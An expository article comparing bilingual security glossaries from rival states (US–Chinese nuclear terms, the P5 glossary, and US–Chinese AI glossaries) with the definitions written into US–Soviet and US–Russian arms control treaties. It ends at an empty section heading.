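# Bilingual glossaries of nuclear and AI terms written by rival states

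## What a glossary between rivals is and why one is written

A bilingual security glossary is a list of terms that experts or officials from rival states compile together, so that each side can tell what the other means by them. American and Chinese scientists published one on nuclear security in 2008. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, known as the P5, published their own in 2015 and a second edition in 2022. Since 2024, American and Chinese experts have published paired glossaries on artificial intelligence. None of these glossaries is a treaty. They exist largely because a term can be translated correctly and still be misunderstood.

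### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually means preventing harm in general, as in aviation, while security often implies an adversary, as at an airport (Center for AI Policy, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, 2025). An interpreter who hears a Chinese official speak of AI *ānquán* therefore has to choose between them. "AI safety" will make an American listener think of systems that fail or behave in ways their designers did not intend, while "AI security" will make them think of hackers, hostile states and national defence. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) studying how Chinese actors approach catastrophic AI risks noted that this ambiguity often blurs the distinction between types of extreme risk.

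Some critics think the problem goes beyond translation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead regulator for AI controls, as evidence that the two sides differ in their basic understanding of the subject. A commentary in The Strategist, an Australian security policy site, goes further and argues that Beijing's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. Chinese officials would presumably reject these hostile readings. But if they are even partly right, an American and a Chinese delegation could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" while intending to do quite different things.

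In English too, writers on AI sometimes use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) observed in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They proposed a separate definition for each term.

Nuclear specialists have got further in separating safety from security. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) uses *hé ānquán* (核安全) for nuclear safety and *hé ānbǎo* (核安保) for nuclear security. The safety entries cover accidents and protecting workers, the public and the environment from radiation. The security entries cover theft, devices built to expose people to radiation, and the rule that two authorised people must be present when anyone handles nuclear material. French already has separate words, *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security. Russian uses one noun, *bezopasnost*, for both, and the glossary's Russian text adds the adjective "physical"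 to mark security.

Even in the nuclear field, the separation of safety from security is incomplete. The 2008 US–Chinese glossary, the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, has separate entries for a nuclear weapon's safety (*ānquánxìng*, 安全性), which means avoiding accidents, and its security (*bǎo'ānxìng*, 保安性), which means preventing unauthorised use. Yet its Chinese title renders "nuclear security" as 核安全, which a reader of the P5 glossary would translate back as "nuclear safety". The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, issued its combined safety and security glossary as an interim edition because differences in usage, particularly in nuclear security, still needed reconciling.

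### Three forms of glossary

An equivalents list pairs terms in two languages, usually without defining them. In the 2008 glossary, the entry for "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" contains only the English phrase, the Chinese 不首先使用核武器 and a pronunciation guide. An interpreter can work from that, and the entry records that both teams accepted the pairing. But a reader can't learn from it whether a no-first-use pledge would still bind a country after a conventional attack on its missile silos. Two governments could use the entry for years without noticing that they disagree about this.

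A consensus glossary gives one agreed definition per term, written in every participating language. The P5 entry for "de-target" (不瞄准) describes "a risk reduction measure" under which, in peacetime, missile systems "are not targeted on the national territory of any state". Experts from five governments could all accept that definition. The published text does not show what they could not accept, because it omits any term they failed to agree on and any clause that one delegation refused. The de-targeting entry does not mention how quickly a crew could restore the old targets or how another state would check. Readers cannot tell whether nobody raised these points or somebody did and failed to get them included.

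In parallel glossaries, each side writes its own definitions of the same terms, and the two sides publish them for comparison. The AI glossaries take this form, with one from American experts convened by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the other from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both define "meaningful human control" of weapons, for example, so readers can compare the American and Chinese definitions.

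Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) lists three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that effective control is possible. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) first cautions that the term is not an official military one and that scholars developed it in their papers. The Chinese experts then explain that they understand it to mean that humans confirm the action at critical points, such as target verification and the moment before a strike.

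The two entries appear to classify some cases differently. If an operator approves every strike with the press of a button but knows little about the targets, the Chinese wording seems to cover the case, while the American wording does not. If an informed operator launches a well-tested weapon that picks its own target inside a small area, that might satisfy the American wording, but it lacks the human confirmation of the target that the Chinese wording requires. A list of equivalent terms would not have shown this difference, even if the translations were accurate.

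Parallel entries can also show where one side lacks an equivalent term. For "decision point", an American term for the moment at which a commander expects to make a key decision, the Chinese experts could offer only "a similar concept", namely decision-making. The weakness of the form is that it shows differences without resolving them. The American experts also stated that they offered no definition as "official or authoritative", though they drew on government publications where they could, so a difference between two entries may be between the two groups of scholars rather than their governments.

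A single glossary can mix these forms. In their preface to the 2008 glossary, the two chairs explained that they only paired most of its roughly 1,000 terms, wrote common definitions for others, and gave several meanings where usage varied within one language. The entry for "nuclear weapon" has four definitions, including one from NATO and one from Russia.

### Who writes them

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between governments, whose representatives can commit their states. Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts, such as academics and retired officers, who speak for themselves but may brief their governments. The P5 glossary came out of Track 1 talks, while the 2008 glossary and the AI glossaries came out of Track 2.

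The line between official and unofficial work is not sharp. The US Department of Energy funded the American work on the 2008 glossary. The AI experts met discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly, as the conveners explain in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 the two heads of state agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue.

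The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the only nuclear-weapon states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The other parties have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all parties, including the five, have undertaken to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The parties normally meet every five years at the NPT Review Conference to examine how well they have kept the treaty. The five must therefore regularly show the others some progress, and they can point to a glossary. China submitted the 2022 edition to the tenth conference as a working paper on behalf of all five (P5, 2021).

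### Understanding, commitment and threshold

A shared word can help people understand each other, commit a state to a meaning, or mark a threshold. Readers can easily credit a glossary with one of these effects when it has achieved only another.

Each party can understand what the other means by a term without agreeing on its definition. The chairs of the 2008 project wrote that where Chinese and English speakers could not agree on a meaning, they should at least understand the usage in the other language.

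A glossary commits a state only if the state accepts that others may hold it to the definitions. The P5 ruled this out in the foreword to theirs. They wrote that the glossary has "no legal status" and that nobody should take its definitions as committing any country "in any legally or politically binding way" in discussions of existing or future agreements. So one of the five could cite an entry in one meeting and argue for a different definition in the next.

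States can also commit to a principle before they have agreed on what it means. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this a clear red line in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* One of them, Sun Chenghao of CISS, suggests extending the principle to other strategic systems, and says its definition and scope would then need further discussion, which could begin in Track 2.

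A threshold is a stated line, such as a quantity, a capability or an act, that is meant to trigger a duty or a response when crossed. Defining the word "limit" does not set a threshold. The P5 entry for "(safety) limit" describes a value that "must not be exceeded" in certain activities, but gives no figure. A number alone does not set a threshold either. The 2008 glossary defines reactor-grade plutonium as plutonium with more than 18% of the isotope plutonium-240, but attaches no duty to crossing that line.

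The entry on "one-point safety" in the same glossary comes much closer. It concerns an accident in which the explosive inside a nuclear weapon goes off at a single point. Under the US military standard, the probability that this releases fission energy equivalent to more than 1.8 kilograms of TNT must be below one in a million. This is a working threshold because it sets a numerical limit on a measurable quantity, and weapons must meet it. But the American military set the requirement, and the Chinese and American scientists only recorded it. A threshold between states would need a definition that both had accepted as binding, and whatever else a treaty definition requires, such as rules for deciding doubtful cases.

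### Stated motives and a suspicion

The people who make glossaries mostly give practical reasons. The two groups behind the 2008 glossary had been meeting for almost 20 years, with interpreters and bilingual members, and still ran into "differing interpretations of terms". The National Academies wrote of the project that communication takes more than translation, because each country attaches its own assumptions to a term. The P5 said they aimed to increase understanding and confidence among themselves and to make discussions with non-nuclear-weapon states easier.

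The AI experts give a similar account. At an event that Brookings (2025) hosted in January 2025, a speaker recalled that participants had identified early on that the lack of shared definitions was "a limiting factor" in understanding each other's views. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, stressed the value of examining how each side defines key concepts, according to China Daily. The newspaper called the result a "shared glossary", which is misleading because the two sides share mostly the list of terms.

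A sceptic may suspect that a glossary is safe work for states that will not negotiate anything of substance. Officials can meet, agree on the meaning of a term, as the P5 did with "detonator", and present a joint document without conceding anything. The P5 disclaimer fits this suspicion well, and some of Sun's advice fits it less directly. Because nuclear forces are so sensitive and the two countries trust each other so little, Sun advises them to deepen the principles they already agree on in military matters "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Sun is not discussing glossaries there, but defining terms is one of the few activities that this cautious approach would still allow.

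In the glossaries' favour, the National Academies credits the 2008 glossary with leading to the P5's government-level one, and Brookings reports that its dialogue narrowed differences and dispelled myths. Both claims come from the organisers, and official work following unofficial work does not prove that one caused the other. The suspicion that a glossary is a substitute for negotiation seems strongest against the P5, whose governments had the power to negotiate but chose to define words, and weaker against Track 2 experts, who had no such power. Even a glossary that begins as a substitute could still be useful if negotiation starts.

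### The glossaries by date

- 2008: the US–Chinese nuclear security glossary, mostly an equivalents list. The US National Academies unveiled it on 20 November, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008).
- 2015: the first edition of the P5 glossary, a consensus glossary that China coordinated.
- 2022: the second edition of the P5 glossary, which the working group completed in 2021.
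- 2024: the first parallel AI glossaries. The American one appeared on 30 August.
- March 2025: additions on AI risk. The American experts added nine terms on 15 March, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) followed on 22 March. The two sides had proposed 20 terms in Munich that February, and each then defined nine.
- 2026: one further American term, on 20 January. By June, CISS was counting three reports on AI terminology from the dialogue.

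## Definitions inside US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties, 1972–2010

American and Soviet negotiators were defining weapons in two languages in their treaties long before anyone published a glossary of these terms. The treaty definitions determined which missiles a country could build.

### What was a "heavy" missile?

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first two agreements limiting strategic weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. According to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), each side promised not to convert launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones. The two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy.

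The Americans were worried about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile, and wanted to keep it out of silos built for the smaller SS-11. They sought a limit on missile volume of about 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of the SS-11. Sidney Graybeal, who had taken part in the talks, described the attempt at a closed hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal thought the Soviet side refused because it already knew how big its next missile, the SS-19, would be.

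In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (1972), the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, agreed to make a unilateral statement in place of a common definition of a heavy ICBM. On the day of signing, his delegation expressed regret at the lack of one. It declared that the United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service. The statement included no number, and the Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree.

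The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that American analysts needed more time to establish its volume precisely; the published transcript has a deletion where the figure might have been. The United States raised the missile with the Soviet Union in early 1975, but the State Department accepted that its size did not violate the agreement. The SS-19 exceeded only a size limit that the United States had stated unilaterally, and Graybeal told the senators that such statements carried no weight with the Soviets.

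The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that terms in SALT I stayed undefined because this suited Soviet interests. Graybeal's account supports that argument on the heavy missile. But the Americans knew about the gap when they signed, and according to Graybeal, some explanations given to Congress suggested that the unilateral statement and other measures had closed it.

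The two sides signed SALT II in June 1979 but never brought it into force. The treaty finally separated light missiles from heavy ones by launch weight and throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the payload). It set the limit at the SS-19, so the missile that the United States had wanted to call heavy became the largest light one. The two sides still had no agreed figures for that limit. The Americans said that they would use 90,000 kilograms of launch weight and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight for their own new light missile, and the Soviet side stayed silent. Senator John Glenn complained that this was the same mistake again. McCrory replied that the figures applied only to the American missile, not the Soviet one.

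### How much is "significantly"?

In 1972, US and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a limit on missile size, so they limited the size of silos instead. They agreed that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased", but argued about the adverb until the day before the signing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records the argument. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, had just cleared with Washington a Soviet text that barred any increase in silo size. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko then offered what he called a concession, that silos would not be "substantially" increased. Kissinger did not want this change. He recalled that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had called "significantly" meaningless. When Kissinger pressed for a limit of 10–15 percent, Leonid Smirnov, a deputy head of the Soviet government, asked what they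 would do about 15½ percent.

Kissinger got his figure on 26 May, when Smith stated that "significantly increased" meant an increase no greater than 10–15%, and the Soviet negotiator confirmed that his side understood it the same way. The limit was still a range instead of a single number, and the wording did not specify whether each dimension could grow by that much. If both could, a silo could be made 15% wider and 15% deeper, which would increase its volume by 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II closed this gap by capping the growth in a silo's volume at 32%, which is what a 15% increase in width produces if the depth stays the same (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

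The silo rule kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos but did not keep out the SS-19, and Graybeal said that "no one should have dreamed" it would.

Both sides were working with the same figure of 740 submarine launchers, but they disagreed about which submarines it covered. Above 740, the Soviet Union would have to retire an older launcher for each new one it put to sea. Smith had explained that the figure came from an American estimate of 708 to 752 launchers, including 100 on the old G and H classes of submarine. Smirnov, however, told Kissinger that they had been discussing only modern submarines. By the end of the evening, they still disagreed about roughly 70 missiles on the diesel-powered G class. They settled the matter by applying the 740 to nuclear-powered submarines, which included the H class but not the G class. However, modern missiles on any Soviet submarine, "regardless of type",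 would count towards the Soviet Union's overall ceiling of 950.

### Missile defence and the speed of a target, 1997

The ABM Treaty barred each side from giving other systems, such as air defences, the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles", and from testing them "in an ABM mode", but it set no numerical threshold for either phrase. In 1973 and 1974, American observers thought that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air defence system was tracking missiles in flight. The Soviet side denied any forbidden test and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety. The activity stopped soon after the United States raised the matter.

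Graybeal thought the vague phrase "in an ABM mode" was useful because exact limits might have encouraged the other side to design around them, whereas general language left room to challenge anything that looked suspicious.

By the 1990s the United States was building theatre defences, meant for use against shorter-range missiles, that came close to what the ABM Treaty restricted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, Russia feared that these defences might be turned against Russian strategic missiles. Outsiders can see what an interceptor is tested against much more easily than they can tell whether it could hit an ICBM, so the negotiators set numerical limits on the test targets.

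Negotiations finished in September 1997 with the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and a second statement issued the same day. The first covered interceptors with a top speed of 3 kilometres per second or less. According to the Arms Control Association, a country could deploy these freely as long as it never tested them against a target missile faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The second statement, which the Federation of American Scientists (1997) reproduces, applied the target's speed limit to "any part of its flight trajectory".

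The speed and range limits on targets are roughly equivalent. A missile needs a speed of at least about 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres, by the standard formula for ballistic flight, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation. To travel 10,000 kilometres, as an ICBM might, it needs at least about 7 kilometres per second. Having both limits still helped, because a missile on a very steep path can reach a high speed but land a short distance away.

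For interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second, the second statement set the same limits on targets and banned basing in space. But each country would still decide for itself whether a fast interceptor that kept to these limits was legal. The most capable theatre defences, which presumably worried Russia most, therefore had no agreed definition.

None of this took effect. According to the text held by NTI (1997), the second statement could enter into force only together with a memorandum that made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration had agreed to submit the memorandum to the Senate but never did. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, which ended the need for a numerical demarcation.

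### New START and the bomber that counts as one

The definitions annex of START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, was in effect a bilingual glossary with legal force. Its terms are listed alphabetically in each language, so each English entry also carries the number of its Russian counterpart, as the Federation of American Scientists' copy shows. The annex defines only terms used elsewhere in the treaty documents.

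The negotiators also wrote the entries to settle doubtful cases. The State Department's *Definitions Annex* defines a bomber as an airplane "of a type, any one of which" was built or later converted to carry bombs or air-to-surface missiles. If one airplane of a type qualifies, they all do, so nobody has to establish what each one can carry. SALT II had a similar rule for missile launchers, with an exception for 177 obsolete American ones.

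New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, kept this method. Its definitions form Part One of a protocol to the treaty. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* has 20 pages of commentary on the definitions, almost as many as on the main treaty. The entry for "heavy bomber" covers "a bomber of a type, any one of which" has a range of more than 8,000 kilometres or is equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

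New START allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 warheads. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* says these limits apply to numbers "as counted" under Article III. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the parties counted the warheads actually on missiles. They counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry.

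The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* criticized a loophole in the treaty, which counts each bomber as one warhead. The United States then had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s, which would count as 60 warheads. At the loads usually given for them, 20 nuclear weapons per B-52 and 16 per B-2, the same aircraft could deliver 1,136. The article doubted that the treaty would necessarily reduce deployed warheads at all.

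Counting one weapon per bomber understates how many a bomber can carry, but the alternatives had problems too. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so a count of the weapons actually on board would have come to about zero, while a count of the maximum load would have included many weapons that were in storage. With the one-per-bomber rule, American and Russian officials who counted the same airfield would get the same answer.

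### When the two texts differ

The Interim Agreement and the 1997 statements exist in English and Russian, "both texts being equally authentic". This means that each version has full legal force, so neither government can dismiss the other's as a bad translation of its own.

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to interpret a treaty whose language versions seem to differ. Each text has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. Interpreters first presume that a term has the same meaning in both texts. If a comparison suggests otherwise, they apply the ordinary rules of interpretation, considering the context, the treaty's purpose and, if necessary, the negotiating record. If a difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Law Council of Australia's *Navigating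 the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* briefly summarizes the rule.

Suppose a treaty uses "safety" in its English text and *bezopasnost*, which can mean safety or security, in its Russian text. An interpreter would presume that the parties intended both words to have the same meaning. If the rest of the treaty dealt only with accidents, "safety" would fit both texts. If it dealt with both accidents and theft, the context would not settle the meaning, and the interpreter would have to rely on the treaty's purpose, which the parties might also dispute.

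Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that Article 33 offers "a mere veneer of certainty", and practice gives this some support. *Article 37*, a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention (another treaty with several authentic texts), reports that courts and tribunals often favour the clearer version or the one in the language they know best.

Arms treaties also usually have no court to settle disputes over their meaning. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, though it accepts much of it as customary law, and neither Washington nor Moscow would let a court rule on its missiles. In practice, the two governments had to reconcile the English and Russian texts themselves. That is a strong reason to put numbers in definitions, because 3,500 kilometres is the same distance in both languages, while even two English speakers may disagree about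 what "significantly" means.

### What a definition needs to work as a limit

Graybeal told the senators that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential to avoiding misunderstandings. The treaties suggest that a definition needs five things to limit anything: a property the other side can observe, a number or a closed list, a counting rule, a way to check, and a forum for disputes.

| | "Heavy" ICBM, SALT I | Slower interceptors, 1997 | Bomber warheads, New START |
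|---|---|---|---|
| Observable property | Missile volume, in the US statement only | Speed of the interceptor; speed and range of test targets | Deployed heavy bombers |
| Number or closed list | None agreed | 3 km/s; 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Part of the 1,550 total |
| Counting rule | None | Exempt if all tests stay within the limits | One warhead per bomber |
| Means of checking | Satellites and other national means | National means and confidence-building measures | National means, data exchange and inspections |
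| Forum | Standing Consultative Commission | Standing Consultative Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

The observable property often stands in for what the parties care about. Around 1966, American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because they could monitor launchers more easily. But a limit on silos did little to restrict the missiles inside them, as the SS-19 showed.

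A definition that lists specific weapons is simple to apply until someone builds a new type. In SALT II, as reprinted by the National Academies, the parties defined existing heavy bombers by naming them. They left the criteria for future bombers to the Standing Consultative Commission, the body they had set up to handle compliance questions. Graybeal reported that working out these criteria had already caused difficulty within the US government, before it had tried to negotiate them with the Soviets.

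Each side checked compliance using what the treaties called national technical means, chiefly satellites. SALT I barred each side from interfering with the other's means or deliberately hiding things from them. These means could not always show what a structure was for. In 1973 the United States saw new silos under construction at Soviet launch sites, which would break the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet side said they were for launch control. Washington was not satisfied until early 1977, after more intelligence and repeated discussions in the commission.

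The commission met in private at least twice a year, so either side could raise doubts without immediately accusing the other of cheating in public. It could also deal with real breaches. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers on time. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until it had. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises.

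These requirements do not resolve Graybeal's worry that a precise limit invites the other side to design around it. The SS-19 shows the danger of vague terms and the New START bomber rule shows the danger of precise ones, and I doubt any drafting could avoid both problems. A glossary such as the P5's, which the five states declared non-binding, can leave such cases undecided, but a threshold for AI development could not.

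### After New START

Treaty definitions bind the parties only while the treaty is in force. In 2021 the two countries extended New START for five years, the maximum it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, while promising to respect the numerical limits, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time and that the United States had shown no interest, preferring a better agreement that included China.

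*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that no nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia remained in force at the end of September. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement would be long and meticulous and would need experts.

In November, the US ambassador to NATO allowed for a new treaty among all the nuclear powers, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). The same month, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Presidents Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Neither development amounts to a negotiation. If one does begin and includes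 China, the drafters will be able to borrow from nearly four decades of treaty definitions in English and Russian, but none of those treaties has an authentic Chinese text.

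## The US–Chinese nuclear security glossary of 2008

Chinese and American scientists began matching the nuclear terms in their two languages in 2006, when no treaty was in prospect. The Americans belonged to the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Chinese belonged to the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control (CSGAC), part of a Beijing peace association that describes itself as non-governmental.

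### The two teams

Ming-Shih Lu, who had retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the American team. Tian Dongfeng of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, chaired the Chinese one. In their preface they thanked Richard Garwin and Hu Side, the senior figures on each side, for technical guidance. Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Hu had worked on Chinese warheads.

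Eight of the ten Chinese members came from the weapons academy or an associated institute in Beijing. The five Americans were a more mixed group and included Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies Chinese strategy.

Six American and ten Chinese experts reviewed the draft. Qian Shaojun, a senior researcher at the Chinese military's General Armament Department, supervised the Chinese review, which checked the defined terms with particular care. Although this was still Track 2 work, people close to the Chinese military could object to any definition they found unacceptable, so the definitions probably carry more weight than the views of ten private scholars would.

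### Choosing and defining the terms

The National Academies asked the teams to list about 1,000 terms, define about 100 of them and agree on the translations. The Chinese side drafted the first list. The teams met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007, exchanged many emails, and settled the text in November 2007. The Beijing publisher printed 2,000 copies in April 2008.

The Chinese first draft may help explain why the glossary includes "hegemonism", "nuclear blackmail" and the "Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence", which are standard terms in Chinese diplomacy. They appear alongside American terms such as "hedging strategy" and "new strategic triad".

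Physics Today called the result the first Chinese–English glossary of nuclear security terms. But the teams had access to a nuclear dictionary project from 2002 and took many entries from existing Chinese reference books.

Where possible, the teams borrowed definitions instead of writing them, preferring international documents, then official government ones, then established reference works. Every defined term has a source, marked "From" if they copied the definition and "Modified from" if they changed it. Borrowing must have prevented some arguments, because neither side had to accept the other's wording where a neutral one existed. Nuclear strategy terms often had no neutral definition to borrow. In several of those entries, the teams recorded who uses the term in which way, with phrases such as "in current U.S. thinking".

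### What an entry contains

The book goes from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English, with the two languages in parallel columns. The simplest entries give only the English term, the Chinese term and its pronunciation in pinyin, the standard system for writing Chinese in Roman letters. Fuller entries add a definition in both languages, its source and sometimes a note or a cross-reference to a related term.

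The English-to-Chinese half has 84 pages of entries. On the first 41, from "absorbed dose" to "nuclear bomb", 74 of the 456 entries (16%) have a definition or a note, and another six are only cross-references. At that rate, the 84 pages would have about 150 defined terms, well above the 100 or so the teams had planned.

The definitions are concentrated where misunderstanding seems most likely. The book's index lists 21 of those 456 terms under nuclear strategy, and 16 of the 21 (76%) have a definition or a note, compared with 58 of the other 435 (13%).

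### Two technical terms

"Equivalent megatonnage" is a way of comparing the destructive power of nuclear arsenals. Doubling a warhead's explosive yield does not double the area it destroys, so analysts raise the yield to the power of two-thirds. The entry gives the formula

EMT = (Y/Y₀)^(2/3)

where Y is the warhead's yield and Y₀ is one megaton. A single one-megaton warhead therefore has an equivalent megatonnage of 1. Eight warheads of 125 kilotons have the same total yield, but each counts as 0.25, so together they come to 2. The formula is identical in both columns, and a Chinese and an American physicist would get the same answer from it.

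The entry for "fissionable material" shows how much an interpreter can gain from a glossary. Fissionable isotopes can undergo fission, though some need fast neutrons. Fissile isotopes can undergo fission with neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. The Chinese words *kělièbiàn* (可裂变, "fissionable") and *yìlièbiàn* (易裂变, "fissile") differ by a single character.

Governments have long discussed a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, which would cover materials such as highly enriched uranium and plutonium. If an interpreter used the word for "fissionable" instead of "fissile", the ban would seem to extend to uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium. Interpreters who are not physicists could easily make that mistake, and the glossary would let them avoid it.

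### Active defence and deterrence

The teams wrote three notes on "active defence" (*jījí fángyù*, 积极防御) instead of a common definition. For China the term describes a whole military strategy, in which the country strikes only after the enemy has struck, prepares actively and uses political struggle to prevent war, and, if war comes, uses counterattacks and offensive operations for defensive ends. In American usage it means limited offensive action and counterattacks to keep an enemy out of a contested area. In missile defence it means shooting down missiles or their warheads, as opposed to building shelters and storing food.

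Giving only the paired terms, without notes, would have been harmful here. An American officer who heard that China's strategy was one of active defence might have thought it meant local counterattacks or interceptors. The notes prevent that mistake, but they do not define what counts as an enemy strike. An American planner would most want to know whether a cyberattack or a declaration of independence by Taiwan would be enough.

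The teams did agree to define "deterrence" (*wēishè*, 威慑) as preventing an action through fear of the consequences. The wording appears to come from a US military dictionary, since they cite that dictionary for the American meaning of active defence. They distinguished deterrence from "compellence" (*wēibī*, 威逼), using threats to make an adversary do something. According to their note, compellence aims to stop an action already under way, while deterrence aims to prevent a future one. Scholars dispute whether Chinese strategists use *wēishè* so narrowly.

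"Nuclear deterrence" has a separate entry, which reflects a large policy difference between the two countries. The entry defines the term only as preventing nuclear attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A note adds that, in principle, nuclear deterrence could also work against conventional, chemical or biological attacks, or even non-military assaults on vital interests. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is consistent with the definition but not with the uses in the note. The United States has never made such a pledge. The teams did not attribute either meaning to either country, so only readers who already know the two policies can see that the entry is about them.

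The teams were more open about "limited deterrence", writing that scholars had reached no consensus on its definition. In some accounts it requires the ability to fight a limited nuclear war and inflict serious damage at every stage of escalation, while in others it refers to France's nuclear forces. The first meaning was sensitive because Johnston had argued in the 1990s that Chinese strategists were attracted to limited deterrence. By contrast, the teams wrote that some Chinese military scholars had "in the past" used the term "maximum deterrence", which relies on nuclear superiority and the threat of a massive strike.

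The teams gave two definitions of "national technical means", a term that covers tools such as satellites. Under the first, one country owns the means and keeps the information for itself, usually as intelligence about other countries' activities. Under the second, a state gathers the information without entering another state's territory and may use it in an international forum to question the other state's compliance. A delegation with only the first definition in mind might treat a rival's satellite photograph as the product of spying, while one with the second in mind would expect to discuss it.

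### When the two columns differ

The teams meant each definition to be the same in both languages. In several entries it is not.

| Term | English column | Chinese column, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that real events trigger | Share of alarms that events which are not real trigger |
| Dissuasion | Persuading other powers not to start a military competition | Persuading other major powers to give up military competition with the United States |
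| Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence | Many international documents have adopted them | Many international documents have adopted them, and they have become recognized norms of international relations |
| Fissionable but not fissile | Uranium-236 and plutonium-240 | Uranium-238 and plutonium-240 |

The English and Chinese definitions of "false-alarm rate" are opposites. If a treaty required monitoring equipment with a false-alarm rate below 5%, fewer than one alarm in 20 could be false under the Chinese definition, but fewer than one in 20 could be real under the English one. The English definition is almost certainly a mistake, since the sentence after it discusses false alarms in the normal sense, but a verification agreement might well need the term.

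The entry on dissuasion is more political. The American policy sounds like an attempt to avoid arms races in general in the English text, but like an attempt to preserve an American lead in the Chinese. Many Chinese analysts would consider the Chinese description more honest, and perhaps the Chinese team did too. The extra clause about the Five Principles, which China and India set out in 1954, likewise gives a Chinese policy a standing in the Chinese text that it lacks in the English.

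The uranium example matters least, because both isotopes are fissionable and neither is fissile, so both columns are correct.

Two expert teams and 16 reviewers missed these differences, though there is no sign that anyone planted them to deceive the other side. If they had appeared in a treaty with two authentic texts, the governments would have had to argue about which version they had agreed to.

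### What a bare pair leaves out

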